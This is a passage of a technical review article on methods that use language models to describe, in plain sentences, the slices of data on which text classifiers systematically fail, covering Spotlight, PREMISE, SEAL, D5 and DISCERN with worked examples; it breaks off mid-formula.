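# Describing the systematic errors of text classifiers in natural language, and whether the descriptions help fix them

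## What systematic errors are and how they have been reported

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed list. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, shops use them to sort reviews into positive and negative, and news services use them to file articles by topic. Most are neural networks that developers train on thousands of texts with correct labels, which come from people or from existing records such as star ratings. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match most of those labels. The developers then measure accuracy, the share of texts classified correctly, on texts that they kept out of training.

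A systematic error is a raised rate of misclassification on texts that share a recognisable property. A classifier can have systematic errors even if its average accuracy is good. Developers want to know the property because it may help them decide what data to collect or when to distrust the output. For a long time they had to find it by reading, or from sample texts and lists of keywords. Since 2022 researchers have also had language models write descriptions, which are statements in ordinary language that are true or false of a single text.

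### A failing slice behind a good average

Suppose a newspaper trains a classifier to file articles under World, Sport, Business or Science, and tests it on 1,000 articles. It gets 920 right, so its accuracy is 92% and its base error rate, the share of all evaluation texts it gets wrong, is 8%. Fifty of the articles are about the business side of sport, such as club takeovers and sponsorship deals, and should be labelled Business. The classifier files 30 of them under Sport, an error rate of 60%, compared with 5.3% (50 of 950) on the other articles.

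Overall accuracy would fall only from 95% to 90% if the classifier got all fifty of those articles wrong instead of right. An editor who looks only at the average therefore cannot tell whether the classifier works on articles about sport business.

A subset picked out by a shared property is a slice of the data. Menon and Srivastava (2024), in *DiScErN*, give the condition for a systematic error formally. Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to text x, and y for the correct label. The classifier has a systematic error on a group c if

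Pr[ f(x) ≠ y, for x in c ] > Pr[ f(x) ≠ y, for x in the whole evaluation set ].

In the example, 0.60 > 0.08, but a small group can satisfy the inequality by chance. At a base error rate of 8%, ten articles drawn at random will include two or more errors about one time in five, which gives them an error rate of at least 20%. *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023) instead counts a slice as an error slice only if accuracy within it falls below a fixed threshold. Under either definition, the gap means more when the group is large. The property also has to be recognisable without knowing whether the classifier was right, since otherwise "the texts it got wrong" would qualify with an error rate of 100%.

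Not every error belongs to such a group. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (Patterson, South and colleagues, 2026), a guide to extracting information from medical records, distinguishes systematic errors from random ones by their cause. Systematic errors share a cause, such as a term missing from the system's dictionary, so one fix removes many of them. Random errors, such as those on new misspellings or very ambiguous phrases, have no common cause, and trying to fix them one at a time makes the system worse elsewhere.

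This is a stricter notion than a raised error rate, since a common cause remains a hypothesis even after the errors have been counted. The sport-business articles satisfy the inequality if club names mislead the classifier, but also if the articles happen to be unusually short and their length causes the errors. Any reported systematic error therefore raises three separate questions: does the stated property fit the texts, is it the cause of the errors, and does knowing it improve anything?

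Some apparent classifier errors are actually wrong labels in the data. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, examined 20,000 Amazon reviews that a sentiment classifier had labelled positive or negative. They looked at the reviews with the highest loss, which is large when the classifier confidently contradicts the recorded label. Almost all of these reviews had the wrong label. One reviewer called a CD a waste of money and thought one star too generous, but the recorded rating was four or five stars.

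Mislabelled texts can also form coherent groups. In *SEAL*, Rajani, Liang and colleagues (2022) found groups of supposed errors, with names such as "trashy movies" and "terrible food", whose texts were labelled positive. In many of these cases the classifier was right and the labels needed correcting.

### Where systematic errors come from

Menon and Srivastava name two usual sources of systematic errors. One is the shortcut, a surface feature that a classifier uses although it does not determine the correct label. The best-known case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis of each type. A quick way to contradict a caption is to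 negate something in it. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was not taking money for them.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how much such habits reveal about the label. They trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should have done no better than always guessing the most common label, which gets 34.3% of the SNLI test set right, but it got 67.0%. Words like "nobody", "no" and "never" were strong signs of contradiction.

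They then split the test set into an easy part, which the hypothesis-only classifier had classified correctly, and a hard part, which it had not. DIIN, the best of the three full models they tested, scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. This is the newspaper example on real data, except that the texts in the hard part share only the fact that another classifier failed on them, so a developer learns little about what those texts are like.

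Shortcuts of this kind have persisted. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on inference data written by language models instead of crowd workers. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are still the top features a hypothesis-only model uses to recognise contradictions.

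The other source is a shortage of training examples. D'Eon and colleagues examined a sentiment classifier that was trained only on English sentences and consistently labeled Spanish reviews negative, so its errors were on the positive ones. The cause was the lack of Spanish examples in the training data, not misleading clues left by annotators.

### Manual analysis and exemplars

The oldest way to find systematic errors is to read the cases where the classifier's output differs from the reference label and look for the cause of each. Patterson and colleagues still prescribe this method in 2026. They warn that a developer who inspects the final test set will tune the system to it, even unintentionally, so the analysis should use a separate development set (machine-learning papers usually say "validation set").

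A good analyst can write the most informative kind of report, because it can include a cause and a proposed fix. But reading is slow, and the analyst has to count the successes as well as the mistakes to get an error rate. In the newspaper example, 30 of the 80 misfiled articles are about sport business. The evaluation set holds fifty sport business articles, so their error rate is 60%. If the set held 500, the same 30 errors would be a rate of 6%, below the base rate.

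Later methods automate the grouping. They represent each text as an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. An algorithm groups nearby texts into clusters, and the developer reads sample texts, called exemplars, instead of a description of each cluster.

Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, searches the embedding space for a single region where the classifier does badly. It gives each text a weight

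kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0),

where xᵢ is the text's embedding, μ is the centre of the region and τ sets how narrow the region is. The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge. The algorithm moves μ and changes τ to make the weighted average loss as large as possible, subject to a minimum on the total weight. Without that minimum it would shrink onto the single worst text. For text data, d'Eon and colleagues set the minimum at 5% of the dataset. After finding one region they discount the losses inside it and search again.

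On the Amazon reviews, the first region contained the Spanish reviews. The second contained long-winded reviews of novels, and the third contained reviews that mentioned returns and customer service, which the classifier rated as extremely negative. The algorithm was given no information about languages or product types. The main finding is that regions of high loss often correspond to something a person can recognise.

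With photographs, d'Eon and colleagues could glance at a page of exemplars and see a pattern, such as faces in profile. They found it hard to spot patterns by reading reviews, so they listed the words that were unusually common in each region. The list for the Spanish reviews clearly identified the language ("que", "est", "como"), but the list for the novels began "super, wearing, job, prefer, bigger", which would not suggest novels to a reader.

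Spotlight can also miss systematic errors. It takes its embeddings from the classifier under study, and d'Eon and colleagues point out that a classifier dominated by a shortcut may place texts according to that shortcut alone. The failing texts are then scattered instead of grouped in a region that Spotlight could find, so a search that finds nothing does not prove that the classifier is free of systematic errors.

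### Predefined features and token patterns

If exemplars are hard to interpret, one remedy is to choose in advance the features that explanations can use. Hua and colleagues drew up 38 features for their benchmark, DEIM. Some concern the surface of the text, such as length or foreign words, and others concern its grammar, such as negation, the passive voice or deeply nested sentences. A third group covers things like sentiment, toxicity and the religion or gender of the people mentioned. Each feature comes with a program that detects or measures it.

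Their clustering method, Edisa, groups texts jointly by embedding, the classifier's predicted probabilities, and the distance between those probabilities and the correct label. For each error slice, a statistical test picks out the features significantly more common inside the slice than outside. The reader gets a short list of these features, perhaps "negation; long sentence".

Edisa located errors fairly well. Across nine datasets, BERT, a widely used language network, misclassified 63.3% of the new texts that Edisa flagged as error-prone. It misclassified 51.3% of the same number of texts when they were the ones it was least confident about, and 31.2% when they were chosen at random. For two other networks, Edisa's advantage over choosing low-confidence texts was smaller, at about seven and four percentage points.

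Edisa was much weaker at explaining errors. Hua and colleagues built test sets in which half the texts were misclassified and shared one known feature, and the other half were drawn at random. They checked how well Edisa gathered the first half, the planted texts, into error slices. Averaged over datasets, recall (the share of planted texts that it gathered) was 59.1%, but precision (the share of gathered texts that were planted) was 19.4%. DOMINO, an earlier method made for images, did about the same.

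As a blunt repair, they also changed the predicted label of every flagged text. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points on average for BERT and fell by 0.2 for ELECTRA, the strongest of the three networks. This repair uses only the list of flagged texts, not the feature names, so it is not evidence that the explanations themselves help.

A fixed list may also lack a feature that describes the error. None of the 38 features corresponds to "the business side of sport". The nearest are counts of organisations and of sums of money, which would be just as high for ordinary business news, and the newspaper's classifier handles that well. Hua and colleagues say that one feature per slice is an oversimplification.

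*Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) instead describes errors using words from the texts themselves. Its algorithm, PREMISE, looks for combinations of words that occur mainly in misclassified texts. In the paper's toy example, a system answers questions about pictures, and "how" and "many" occur together only in the questions it gets wrong, which suggests that the system cannot count. "Ducks" is also common, but it appears in right and wrong cases alike, so it does not help explain the errors. A pattern can also require exactly one of several alternatives, as in "what" plus one of "color", "colors" or "colour".

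The difficulty is to choose among millions of possible patterns without returning thousands of near-duplicates. PREMISE relies on the minimum description length principle, according to which the best model M of some data D is the one that minimises

L(M) + L(D | M),

the number of bits needed to write down the model plus the number needed to write down the data with the model's help. A pattern earns a place only if it shortens the description of the data by more than it costs to state.

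Take the newspaper's articles again, and say that the word "sponsorship" occurs in 20 of the 1,000. Someone who wants to transmit which 20 they are must single out one of C(1000, 20) possible sets, and this takes log₂ C(1000, 20) ≈ 138 bits. Now let the receiver already know which 80 articles the classifier got wrong. If 16 of the 20 are among those 80, the sender can deal with the two groups separately, at a cost of

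log₂ C(80, 16) + log₂ C(920, 4) ≈ 55 + 35 = 90 bits.

That saves almost 50 bits. Adding the word to the list of patterns takes roughly 30 bits with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so "sponsorship" is included. A word with only 2 of its 20 occurrences among the errors, about as many as expected by chance, saves only 2 bits and is left out. Redundant patterns are also left out, because once one pattern covers the occurrences, a second saves few additional bits.

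PREMISE cannot examine every set of patterns, so it starts from single words and tries extending and merging its current patterns. It keeps the change that saves the most bits, if that change also passes a significance test. It considers words as alternatives to each other only if they are close together in a general-purpose embedding.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns*, Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues (2023) tested their method, PREMISE, on synthetic data with planted patterns. It recovered nearly all of them in conditions where most rival methods failed. They then applied it to three real systems, two that answer questions about pictures and one that marks names in running text. For Visual7W, the older of the two question-answering systems, PREMISE found patterns for counting, colours and spatial position. For the newer one, LXMERT,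 it again found patterns for counting, but none for colours or position. The researchers note that the counting result was expected, because others had already identified that weakness by hand. This agreement is some reassurance that the patterns mean what they seem to mean.

The system that marks names had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.93 on the news data it was trained for, but only 0.61 on a broader collection. PREMISE summarised the errors in 190 patterns, while an earlier method that explains one prediction at a time produced 4,100. Some patterns exposed flaws in the broader collection. "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel" led to Bible excerpts in which nobody had marked any names.

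Hedderich and colleagues then retrained the system on sentences containing the top 50 patterns, with five sentences for each pattern. F1 rose to 0.67, compared with 0.62 after retraining on random sentences. Unlike in the label-changing repair, the sentences were chosen using the patterns. But they were compared only with random sentences, so we don't know how well a simpler selection rule would have done. The system also marks names rather than classifying whole texts, so the result applies to topic or sentiment classifiers only by analogy.

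### Short labels written by a language model

Rajani and colleagues' tool SEAL was an early step towards describing errors in ordinary language. It takes the one or two per cent of evaluation texts with the highest loss, clusters their embeddings, and asks the language model GPT-3 for a short, precise label for each cluster. Rajani and colleagues then measured the classifier's accuracy on all evaluation texts that matched the label.

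| Label written by GPT-3 | Reviews in group | Accuracy in group | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club reviews (Yelp) | 574 | 90% | 95% |
| Frozen custard reviews (Yelp) | 37 | 83% | 95% |
| Waterfront business reviews (Yelp) | 11 | 72% | 95% |
| Eragon book reviews (Amazon) | 28 | 67% | 89% |
| SD card reviews (Amazon) | 13 | 61% | 89% |

The main finding is that a language model can name groups on which a sentiment classifier does worse than average, without a list of features prepared in advance. The size of the difference is less certain. The evidence for clubs is convincing, with about 57 errors compared with the 29 expected from the overall error rate. The waterfront figure is based on only three errors in eleven reviews, and the researchers found that group by searching among the worst mistakes.

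GPT-3 also tended to give generic labels, such as "customer reviews of products", to groups of more than 25 texts, so Rajani and colleagues split clusters until each had fewer than 25. The tool did not check whether a label fit every text in its group. Of the three sample reviews the researchers print from a group labelled "Terrible dry cleaners in Phoenix", one is about dry cleaning, one is about a bar and one is about a bead shop.

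A label can fit a group of errors without explaining them. Frozen custard, for example, seems unlikely to confuse a sentiment classifier. A case study in the same paper suggests a more likely cause. A user exploring the Yelp errors noticed that the classifier tended to call reviews negative when the customer had expected little and was pleasantly surprised. GPT-3's labels did not capture this pattern. One printed example, by a diner who expected nothing great from a chain restaurant and came away happy, is in a group named "Chain restaurant reviews".

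### What a sentence can express and what it gives up

"The customer expected a bad experience and had a good one" is easy to write as a sentence but almost impossible to express as a list of keywords, because a disappointed customer uses the same words ("expected", "great", "surprised") in a different arrangement. Tone and stance are generally hard to capture with keywords because they depend on how the parts of a text relate to each other. Menon and Srivastava give an example from news articles, in which a language model described one failing cluster and revised its description after feedback from a second model. The final description singles out articles that involve a debate and is more specific than the first. They also object that choosing good keywords requires knowledge of the domain, and that even good keywords may not cover every type of error.

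Combinations of conditions are another case. PREMISE can require several words at once, but its patterns contain no "not", and sport business is most naturally described by what it excludes. The newspaper's failing slice might look like this in each form of report:

| Form of report | What the developer receives | How to tell whether a new article belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars | Ten of the fifty articles, in full | Guess what the ten have in common |
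| Predefined features | Many organisations; many sums of money | Run the detectors |
| Token patterns | "sponsorship"; "club" with "shares" | Search for the words |
| Short label | Football business articles | Judge the topic |
| Sentence | The article is about the ownership or finances of a sports club and does not report a match | Judge whether the sentence is true of it |

The last column shows that the sentence, unlike the keywords, gives no fixed rule for which articles match. Anyone who searches for "club" and "shares" gets the same articles every time. But a person or model has to decide whether an article about a player's salary concerns "the finances of a sports club", and two judges may well disagree.

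The reported error rate for the slice then depends on the judge. Suppose a model acting as the judge correctly accepts all fifty sport-business articles but also wrongly accepts one in twenty of the other 950. The slice now has about 97 articles, of which roughly 33 are misclassified, so the measured error rate drops from 60% to about 33% even though the classifier and the sentence haven't changed.

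## How language models write and check a description

A language model will write a plausible description of almost any group of texts, even if they have little in common. SEAL used the label GPT-3 produced without checking it. Other methods have one model, the explainer, write the description and a second, the evaluator, judge whether it is true of individual texts. Depending on which texts are compared, passing this check can mean that the description separates errors from correct predictions or that it separates a cluster from the texts around it.

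### Describing how two sets of texts differ

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that takes two sets of texts, D₀ and D₁, and looks for a statement that is true more often of texts in D₁ than of texts in D₀. The sets can contain any texts, such as last year's and this year's tweets about the pandemic.

The explainer was GPT-3, which could read only about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. The researchers therefore gave it five texts from each set and asked it to complete the sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". They prevented it from using words like "group" and cut its answer off at the first comma or full stop. Without these controls, GPT-3 tended to write answers like "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". The evaluator can only check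 one claim about individual texts, but this answer makes two claims, and the second is about a whole set.

Five texts are a small sample, and the sets usually overlap, so some of the five may lack the property that distinguishes their set. To get more typical samples, Zhong and colleagues trained another network, RoBERTa-Large, to predict which set a text came from. They drew samples from three pools: the 5% of texts it classified most confidently, the top 20%, and all the texts. Ten samples from each pool and two completions per sample gave 60 candidate descriptions.

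The evaluator's job is to rank the candidates. Let h(x₁, x₀) be 1 if people would say that the description fits text x₁ better than text x₀, and 0 otherwise. The classification accuracy of the description is

CA(h) = E[ h(x₁, x₀) ], with x₁ drawn at random from D₁ and x₀ from D₀.

This is the share of random pairs in which a reader with only the description would correctly identify which text came from which set. A description that fits both sets equally well scores 0.5, and one that separates them perfectly scores 1.

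Paying people to judge every pair would have been expensive, so the researchers used UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. It received both texts and a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" Write V(s, x₁, x₀) = 1 if the model answers yes for description s with x₁ as sentence A, and 0 if it answers no. A model that tends to say yes would make every description look good, so the researchers also asked the question with the texts swapped and combined the two answers:

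ĥ(x₁, x₀) = ½ [ V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1 ].

Each pair scored 1 if the model output "yes" only in the right order, 0 if it output "yes" only in the wrong order, and ½ if it gave the same answer both times. The system averaged these scores over 400 random pairs for each candidate description and returned the five highest-scoring ones.

Because neither model had already been trained for its role, the researchers put together 302 descriptions, had GPT-3 write texts to match them, and paid crowd workers to check the matches. They then trained the explainer to produce a description from five matching and five non-matching texts, and the evaluator to tell the two kinds of text apart.

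Even after this training, the explainer sometimes wrote descriptions that had nothing to do with the texts or that described a detail of only one text. One candidate description was that the texts contain the word "turned", which shows that the weather had turned. The evaluator helps to remove such candidates because they hold for few of the 400 pairs, but it also makes mistakes. Its accuracy was well below 1 on 54 classification tasks, even when it used descriptions of the positive class written by people. It was also less reliable than a simple rule at detecting hyperlinks in text messages.

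The same system can describe a cluster if D₁ is the cluster and D₀ is everything else. Zhong and colleagues tried this on ten clusters of Wikipedia sentences. One of the researchers read 20 sentences from each cluster and wrote a description, then picked the best of the system's five descriptions. Crowd workers judged both sets, and the system's descriptions averaged a classification accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the researcher's. Ten clusters is a small sample, and letting a person choose among the system's answers improved its results, but the comparison suggests that by 2022 a language model could describe a cluster about as well as a person.

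### A stated goal and a held-out half

With 400 pairs per candidate, luck can move an estimate by a few hundredths. Even if all 60 candidates were worthless, one or two would typically score 0.55 or higher. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, handle this problem more carefully. Their system, D5, compares two collections of texts, A and B, and splits each into an exploration half and a validation half. It writes and filters its descriptions using the exploration halves, and leaves the validation halves for people to check the results later.

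In D5, the user also states a goal, which goes into the explainer's prompt, because a description can be accurate but useless. For example, if someone compares high-scoring and low-scoring essays to learn about style, "achieves higher scores" separates them perfectly but isn't about style. The researchers rated 400 candidate descriptions from 100 problems without knowing which prompts had included the goal. They judged 79% of the descriptions written with the goal to be directly relevant, compared with 52% of those written without it.

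The evaluator now judges one text at a time. Let T(h, x) be the certainty, from 0 to 1, that description h is true of text x. For the final check, this is the average answer of three crowd workers. The validity of the description is

V(h) = E[ T(h, x) for x in A ] − E[ T(h, x) for x in B ].

With yes-or-no answers, validity (V) is the share of texts in A that match the description minus the share in B. A description that is true of 40% of the texts in A and 10% of those in B has a validity of 0.30. Validity converts directly to classification accuracy (CA). If a pair counts as ½ when both or neither of its texts match, then CA = (1 + V)/2, so a validity of 0.30 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.65. The practical advantage of the new form is that a user can apply the description to a single new text, whereas "is longer" only makes sense for a pair.

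Using the exploration halves, GPT-3 proposes 60 candidate descriptions from prompts with different sample texts. Flan-T5, a language model further trained on crowd workers' judgements, estimates the validity of each. A statistical test then gives each candidate a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the description applied equally often to texts in both collections. D5 discards candidates with a p-value above 0.001. If none of the 60 descriptions reflected a real difference, an average of three would pass the usual cut-off of 0.05, compared with 0.06 at a cut-off of 0.001. The system then swaps A and B and repeats these steps.

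A small p-value is good evidence that a difference exists, but with thousands of texts even a slight difference will pass. Zhong and colleagues had crowd workers check 21 descriptions on the validation halves and kept 13. These are the five that they discuss in detail:

| Description (shortened) | More common in | Validity, evaluator | Validity, crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for fair treatment of immigrants | Obama's speeches, against Trump's | 0.35 | 0.16 |
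| Refers to illegal immigrants as criminals | Trump's speeches, against Obama's | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Has an informal tone | Inference examples that one classifier got right and another got wrong | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Mentions lack of legroom | Reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary, against the parent airline | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Mentions children or family | Happy moments reported by women, against men | 0.11 | 0.08 |

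The evaluator's estimate is higher in every row, and at least twice as high in four of the five. Part of the gap may arise because D5 chose these descriptions for doing well on the exploration halves. The rest is presumably because the model and the crowd workers interpreted the descriptions differently. Across the 13 descriptions, the two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.71, so the evaluator ranked the descriptions reasonably well but was poor at estimating how large the differences were.

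### Errors as one of the two sets

The same formula applies to error analysis if A holds the texts a classifier got wrong and B holds those it got right. Zhong and colleagues list error analysis as a use of D5. In the newspaper example, 30 of the 80 misfiled articles and 20 of the 920 correctly filed ones are about the business side of sport. The description "The article is about the business side of sport" therefore has match rates of 37.5% and 2.2%, and a validity of 0.35.

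Validity depends on the share of errors that match the description, whereas the slice's error rate is the share of matching texts that are errors (60%). If five articles about chess were all misfiled, their error rate would be 100%, but a description of them would have a validity of 5/80, or about 0.06. Ranking descriptions by validity therefore favours systematic errors that account for many mistakes, which is usually what a developer wants.

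The row about informal tone comes from a variant of this analysis. The researchers trained one classifier on SNLI and another on MNLI, an inference dataset that covers more genres. They then compared the MNLI examples that only the SNLI classifier got right with those that only the MNLI classifier got right. They suggest that the broader training data prepared the MNLI classifier for informal language. If so, the informal examples should be the ones that only the MNLI classifier got right, but the researchers report them in the other set, so the direction of the result is unclear.

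Contrasting all errors with all correct predictions is a problem because it mixes different kinds of error. If the newspaper's explainer receives five misfiled articles at random, on average fewer than two of them are about sport business. Later language models can read far more than five texts at a time, but the thirty errors about sport business are still mixed in with the fifty others.

D5 can return several descriptions, one for each kind of error, but its scoring doesn't reward variety. For a set of airline reviews, it returned one description about rude and unprofessional staff and another about rude and unhelpful staff. PREMISE, the token-pattern method of Hedderich and colleagues, also contrasts errors with correct predictions but leaves out redundant patterns.

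### The refinement loop in DISCERN

Menon and Srivastava avoid the mixture with DISCERN, a method that clusters the texts first and then writes one description for each failing cluster.

1. Split the validation texts by their correct label, so that the method compares Business articles only with other Business articles.
2. Turn each text into an embedding and cluster the embeddings. The algorithm, agglomerative clustering, starts with every text on its own and keeps merging the two closest groups until the closest remaining groups are more than a set distance apart. The clusters usually contain 10 to 60 texts.
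3. Compute the classifier's error rate on each cluster and keep the clusters whose rate is above the base error rate.
4. Give the explainer up to 64 texts from one of these clusters and ask for a description.
5. Ask the evaluator, for each text inside the cluster and for texts outside it, whether the description is true of it. The answers give the inside and outside match rates.
6. Stop if the inside rate is above 80% and the outside rate is below 20%. Otherwise, show the explainer where the description went wrong, ask for a new one, and return to step 5, for at most five rounds.

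The embeddings come from a general-purpose OpenAI model, not from the classifier under study, so a shortcut cannot scatter the failing texts as it can in Spotlight. But general-purpose embeddings mostly reflect a text's topic, so errors that share a tone or sentence structure across many topics could end up in different clusters. Menon and Srivastava point out another weakness, that the distance setting determines how broad the clusters are.

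Step 3 is lenient, since small clusters can exceed the base error rate by chance. One of their classifiers, trained on a small part of the AG News collection of news articles, had a base error rate of 24%. At that rate, a cluster of ten ordinary articles would pass 45% of the time. This matters less for the other two datasets, because the median error rate in their failing clusters was 100% for TREC, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they ask for, and 73% for a set of tweets about COVID-19.

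The main experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the explainer. Its first prompt contains the texts of the cluster and instructions to write a one-line statement that includes the name of the class. The model must first note the sentences' type, topic and other shared attributes. The statement is supposed to fit only these texts, but the prompt includes no others for comparison, so the model can't use it to check which shared features are just as common elsewhere.

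The evaluator's prompt contains one text and the description, with instructions to answer yes or no, and to answer no if unsure. Answering no when unsure tends to lower both match rates. It helps exclude texts that fit only loosely, but a good description may fail because its inside rate is too low.

If a description fails, the explainer (GPT-3.5) gets a longer prompt with the cluster again, the failed description, the cluster texts it matched, and the texts outside the cluster it wrongly matched. The model must first write what each group of texts emphasises and why the description did not separate them. It then writes a simple new description that captures the difference, which may be in syntax, topic or writing style. The new description must differ from the old one and must not mention the clusters.

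Menon and Srivastava chose Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an openly available model from Mistral, as the evaluator. They did not reuse the explainer, GPT-3.5, because language models tend to favour their own output, so it might have accepted descriptions that another reader would reject. Of the open models they compared, Mixtral agreed best with reference judgements from GPT-4 Turbo on texts from ten clusters. This comparison does not directly show how well Mixtral agrees with people.

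*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives some idea of how much a judging model's mistakes can matter, though for a different kind of explanation. It examined descriptions of a language model's internal features that the judge had marked as wrong. The judge was at fault in 11% of these cases and poor reference labels in 43.5%. Only 27% were ordinary mistakes by the explainer. DISCERN has no reference labels, so it avoids the largest of these problems. But a wrong judgement could do more harm in a loop, because the explainer rewrites its description in response.

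*A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026) tests the evaluator more thoroughly. It also pairs an explainer with an evaluator, but it explains a model's outputs, not groups of errors. The researchers tested several evaluators on deliberately introduced errors, using three versions of the prompt. The best was qwen3:30b, which still performed well when they simplified the prompt. They then ran the explainer and evaluator in a loop on 65 faulty cases, with up to ten rounds each.

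More rounds give the explainer more chances to improve a description, but also more chances to fit it to the sample, because DISCERN measures match rates on the same validation texts that it uses for feedback. A description that passes on the fifth attempt may do so partly because of those particular texts, and its match rates are likely to be somewhat worse on new ones. Checking descriptions on a held-out half of the texts, as D5 does, would be a simple remedy.

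### Descriptions before and after refinement

Menon and Srivastava show one cluster from each dataset with its first and final descriptions. The AG News cluster includes articles about a judge striking down a Pennsylvania law on blocking websites, a federal regulator claiming authority over internet telephony, and cable companies opposing city broadband networks.

| Dataset | First description | Refined description |
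|---|---|---|
| AG News | "Sci/Tech news articles discuss legal and regulatory challenges in internet and technology sectors" | Legal and regulatory issues in these sectors "are debated in various news articles" |
| TREC | Questions about history and entertainment, each asking about a specific entity or event | Specific queries about history and entertainment, with a focus on individual entities or events |
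| COVID tweets | Reports of price gouging and inflated prices that lead to official action and calls for accountability | "Combatting price gouging and inflated prices during the COVID-19 crisis" |

Menon and Srivastava count the word "debated" as a gain in precision. They have a point, since each of the three printed articles involves a dispute, and an article that merely explained a new regulation would fit the first description but not the second. But discussing challenges and debating issues differ only slightly, and the paper doesn't give the match rates of the two versions, so a reader can't tell how many outside texts the change excluded. The refined sentence also includes the phrase "various news articles", although the evaluator has to apply it to one article at a time.

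The other two examples are less convincing. The TREC descriptions have nearly the same content in a different order. The refined tweet description fits the three printed tweets badly. One tweet asks whether Australia's central bank has lost control of the economy, one criticises a broadcaster's coverage of people on social assistance, and one links to an article against rationing food instead of raising prices.

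Three examples are too few to show how much refinement usually helps. In retraining experiments, the refined descriptions led to slightly higher accuracy than the first ones in most settings, so refinement may help more than these examples suggest.

### What the thresholds allow

A description that meets the 80% and 20% limits can still match more texts outside the cluster than inside it, because the texts outside usually outnumber those inside. Suppose a class has 300 validation texts, 30 in the failing cluster and 270 outside. A description exactly at the limits matches 24 texts inside the cluster (80% of 30) and 54 outside it (20% of 270), so only 31% of its 78 matches belong to the cluster.

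The share of matches that come from the cluster depends on the cluster's size. With the same total of 300 texts and the same match rates, it is 12% for a cluster of ten and 50% for a cluster of sixty. For half the matches to come from the cluster of thirty, the match rate outside the cluster would have to fall to about 9%.

This weakens the connection between the description and the errors. Suppose the classifier gets 60% of the cluster wrong and 10% of the other texts in the class. If the texts that match the description have the same error rates as the groups they come from, the classifier gets about 20 of the 78 matching texts wrong, or 25%. That is still higher than the 15% for the class as a whole, but a developer who used this description to collect new texts would mostly get texts from outside the cluster, which the classifier usually gets right.

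The description in this example has a validity of 0.6, several times higher than any crowd workers measured in the D5 table. So even when a description has high validity, most of its matches may fall outside the intended group if that group is small. Descriptions that pass DISCERN's test may do much better than the minimum, but Menon and Srivastava report only the thresholds, not the match rates of their final descriptions.

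### Describing a cluster and describing an error

DISCERN uses the classifier's mistakes only to choose the clusters. Neither of the explainer's prompts identifies the misclassified texts or includes the labels the classifier gave them. The loop contrasts a cluster with other texts of the same class, so the result describes a region where errors are dense. It may not describe what separates the errors from the correct predictions, inside or outside the cluster.

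Return to the newspaper and suppose that it has 250 Business articles in the evaluation set. The fifty about sport form one cluster. Suppose also that the classifier files these articles under Sport exactly when the headline names a club, which 30 of the 50 headlines do. No headline among the other 200 Business articles names a club, and the classifier gets ten of those articles wrong for unrelated reasons. Two candidate descriptions then compare like this:

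| | About the business side of sport | Headline names a sports club |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate inside the cluster | 50 of 50 (100%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Match rate outside the cluster | 0 of 200 (0%) | 0 of 200 (0%) |
| Result under DISCERN's thresholds | Passes | Fails |
| Match rate among errors | 30 of 40 (75%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Match rate among correct predictions | 20 of 210 (10%) | 0 of 210 (0%) |
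| Validity, errors against correct predictions | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The broad description passes DISCERN's test and the one about headlines fails, because the description about headlines leaves out the twenty articles that the classifier got right. For the same reason, the description about headlines does better when errors are compared with correct predictions.

The loop can also lead the explainer to omit a cause of errors that operates in several clusters. If club names in headlines also misled the classifier on articles about sportswear and television rights, a description that mentioned them would match texts outside the cluster. DISCERN would count these matches as mistakes and prompt the explainer to remove club names from the description, even though they caused the errors.

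The distinction matters less if the classifier gets nearly every text in a cluster wrong, as in the typical failing cluster from TREC. A description of the cluster then also describes the errors in it, though it may still be wrong about the cause. The classifier in the AG News example may fail on disputes about internet regulation because words about courts and governments lead it to choose another class. A developer could reasonably test that guess, but the description gives only the articles' topic.

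Comparing a classifier's errors with its correct predictions does not establish what causes the errors. Zhong and colleagues warn that D5 finds correlations. In their example, women may mention family more often than men when describing happy moments simply because they mention people in general more often.

A developer could combine the two comparisons by first clustering the articles, so that the explainer gets a coherent group, and then asking what distinguishes the 30 misfiled articles in the cluster from the 20 correctly filed ones. But many of DISCERN's clusters contain only ten or twenty texts, so splitting them would leave very few on each side.

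### Feedback from the predictions

Some recent methods use a model's predictions in every round, which DISCERN's loop does not do. These methods were built for purposes other than describing the errors of text classifiers.

The closest is *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026), which works with tables of data instead of texts. It starts from a trained predictor and a language model's hypothesis about what the predictor is missing. The language model turns the hypothesis into a correction, which the method adds to the predictor's output. If the task is classification, the method then collects the cases for which

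p̂(y) < 1 − τ,

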